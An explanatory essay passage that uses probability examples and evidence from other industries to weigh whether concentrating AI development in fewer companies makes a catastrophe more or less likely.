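Suppose three developers each have an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that all three avoid one is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or 94.1 percent, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 5.9 percent. A single developer would be safer only if its own risk were below 5.9 percent, which is nearly three times the risk from each of the three.

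However, developers use similar training methods, read the same research and may rely on the same safety tests. One mistake could therefore cause every developer to fail, just as a flaw in shared code can affect several programs. In the table, each developer's risk stays at 2 percent, but the share of that risk from a cause that would make all three fail together varies.

| Share of each developer's risk that comes from a common cause | Chance of a catastrophe with three developers |
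|---|---|
| None | 5.9% |
| A quarter | 4.9% |
| Half | 4.0% |
| Three-quarters | 3.0% |
| All | 2.0% |

The right-hand column also gives the risk that a single developer would have to stay below to be safer than the three. If all the risk comes from causes common to all three developers, merging them does not by itself reduce it, so a single developer is safer only if it is more careful than each of the three had been.

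The break-even point also falls if careful developers can contain a rival's failure. If they did so half the time, each developer's 2 percent risk would become 1 percent, and the total for three independent developers would be 3.0 percent. Racing raises the break-even point. If it doubled each developer's risk to 4 percent, the total would be 11.5 percent.

The effect of concentration also depends on whether the risk comes from each company or from each model. If every new model carries some risk, a sole developer that trained as many models as three separate developers would be just as likely to cause a catastrophe. Having fewer companies would then help only if they built fewer dangerous models or built them more carefully.

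Rivals abroad reduce what a merger can achieve. Suppose three domestic developers each have a 2 percent risk and a foreign developer has a 10 percent risk. If all the failures are independent, the total risk is 15.3 percent. Merging the three domestic developers into one company with a 2 percent risk lowers the total to 11.8 percent. But if the foreign developer responded by racing harder and its risk rose to 14 percent, the total would be 15.7 percent, slightly higher than without the merger.

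### The best case for using the industry evidence

The people who run AI companies face investors, deadlines and rivals much as managers in other industries do. Makers of injectable drugs neglected factories that hospitals could not inspect, German carmakers polluted air that other people breathed, and DuPont contaminated its neighbors' water. These firms had different products, technologies and numbers of rivals, yet all neglected harms that their customers could not see or did not bear. The pattern therefore probably doesn't depend on the details of any one product.

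The early record of AI companies also looks similar to that of companies in other industries. Some have tied their safety rules to what rivals do, and testers at one have reported having much less time for testing. Anyone who rejects the industry evidence would have to rely more on race models, in which many of the most important numbers are assumed.

### The best case against using it

An AI catastrophe that threatened human extinction would also threaten the leaders of the company that caused it. This gives them a personal reason for caution that managers in most of these industries lacked. DuPont's executives, for example, could expect to escape the harm from PFOA. AI leaders' reason for caution is weaker if they doubt the danger or think a rival will build the system anyway.

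Whether concentration raises or lowers safety also depends on conditions that are hard to observe in AI. Competition among English hospitals was associated with more deaths when hospitals negotiated prices and fewer when the government fixed them. In banking, hundreds of estimates have not established whether concentration usually makes banks safer or riskier. Few studies compare markets with two firms to markets with one, and those that do cover small-town banks and Chilean inspection stations, which could not cause a global catastrophe.

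This objection applies most to numerical estimates. An estimate of how hospital concentration affects heart attack deaths can't be converted into a risk of losing control of AI. The observation that firms tend to neglect what their customers can't check is easier to apply, because outsiders can look for the same behavior at an AI company before any catastrophe happens.
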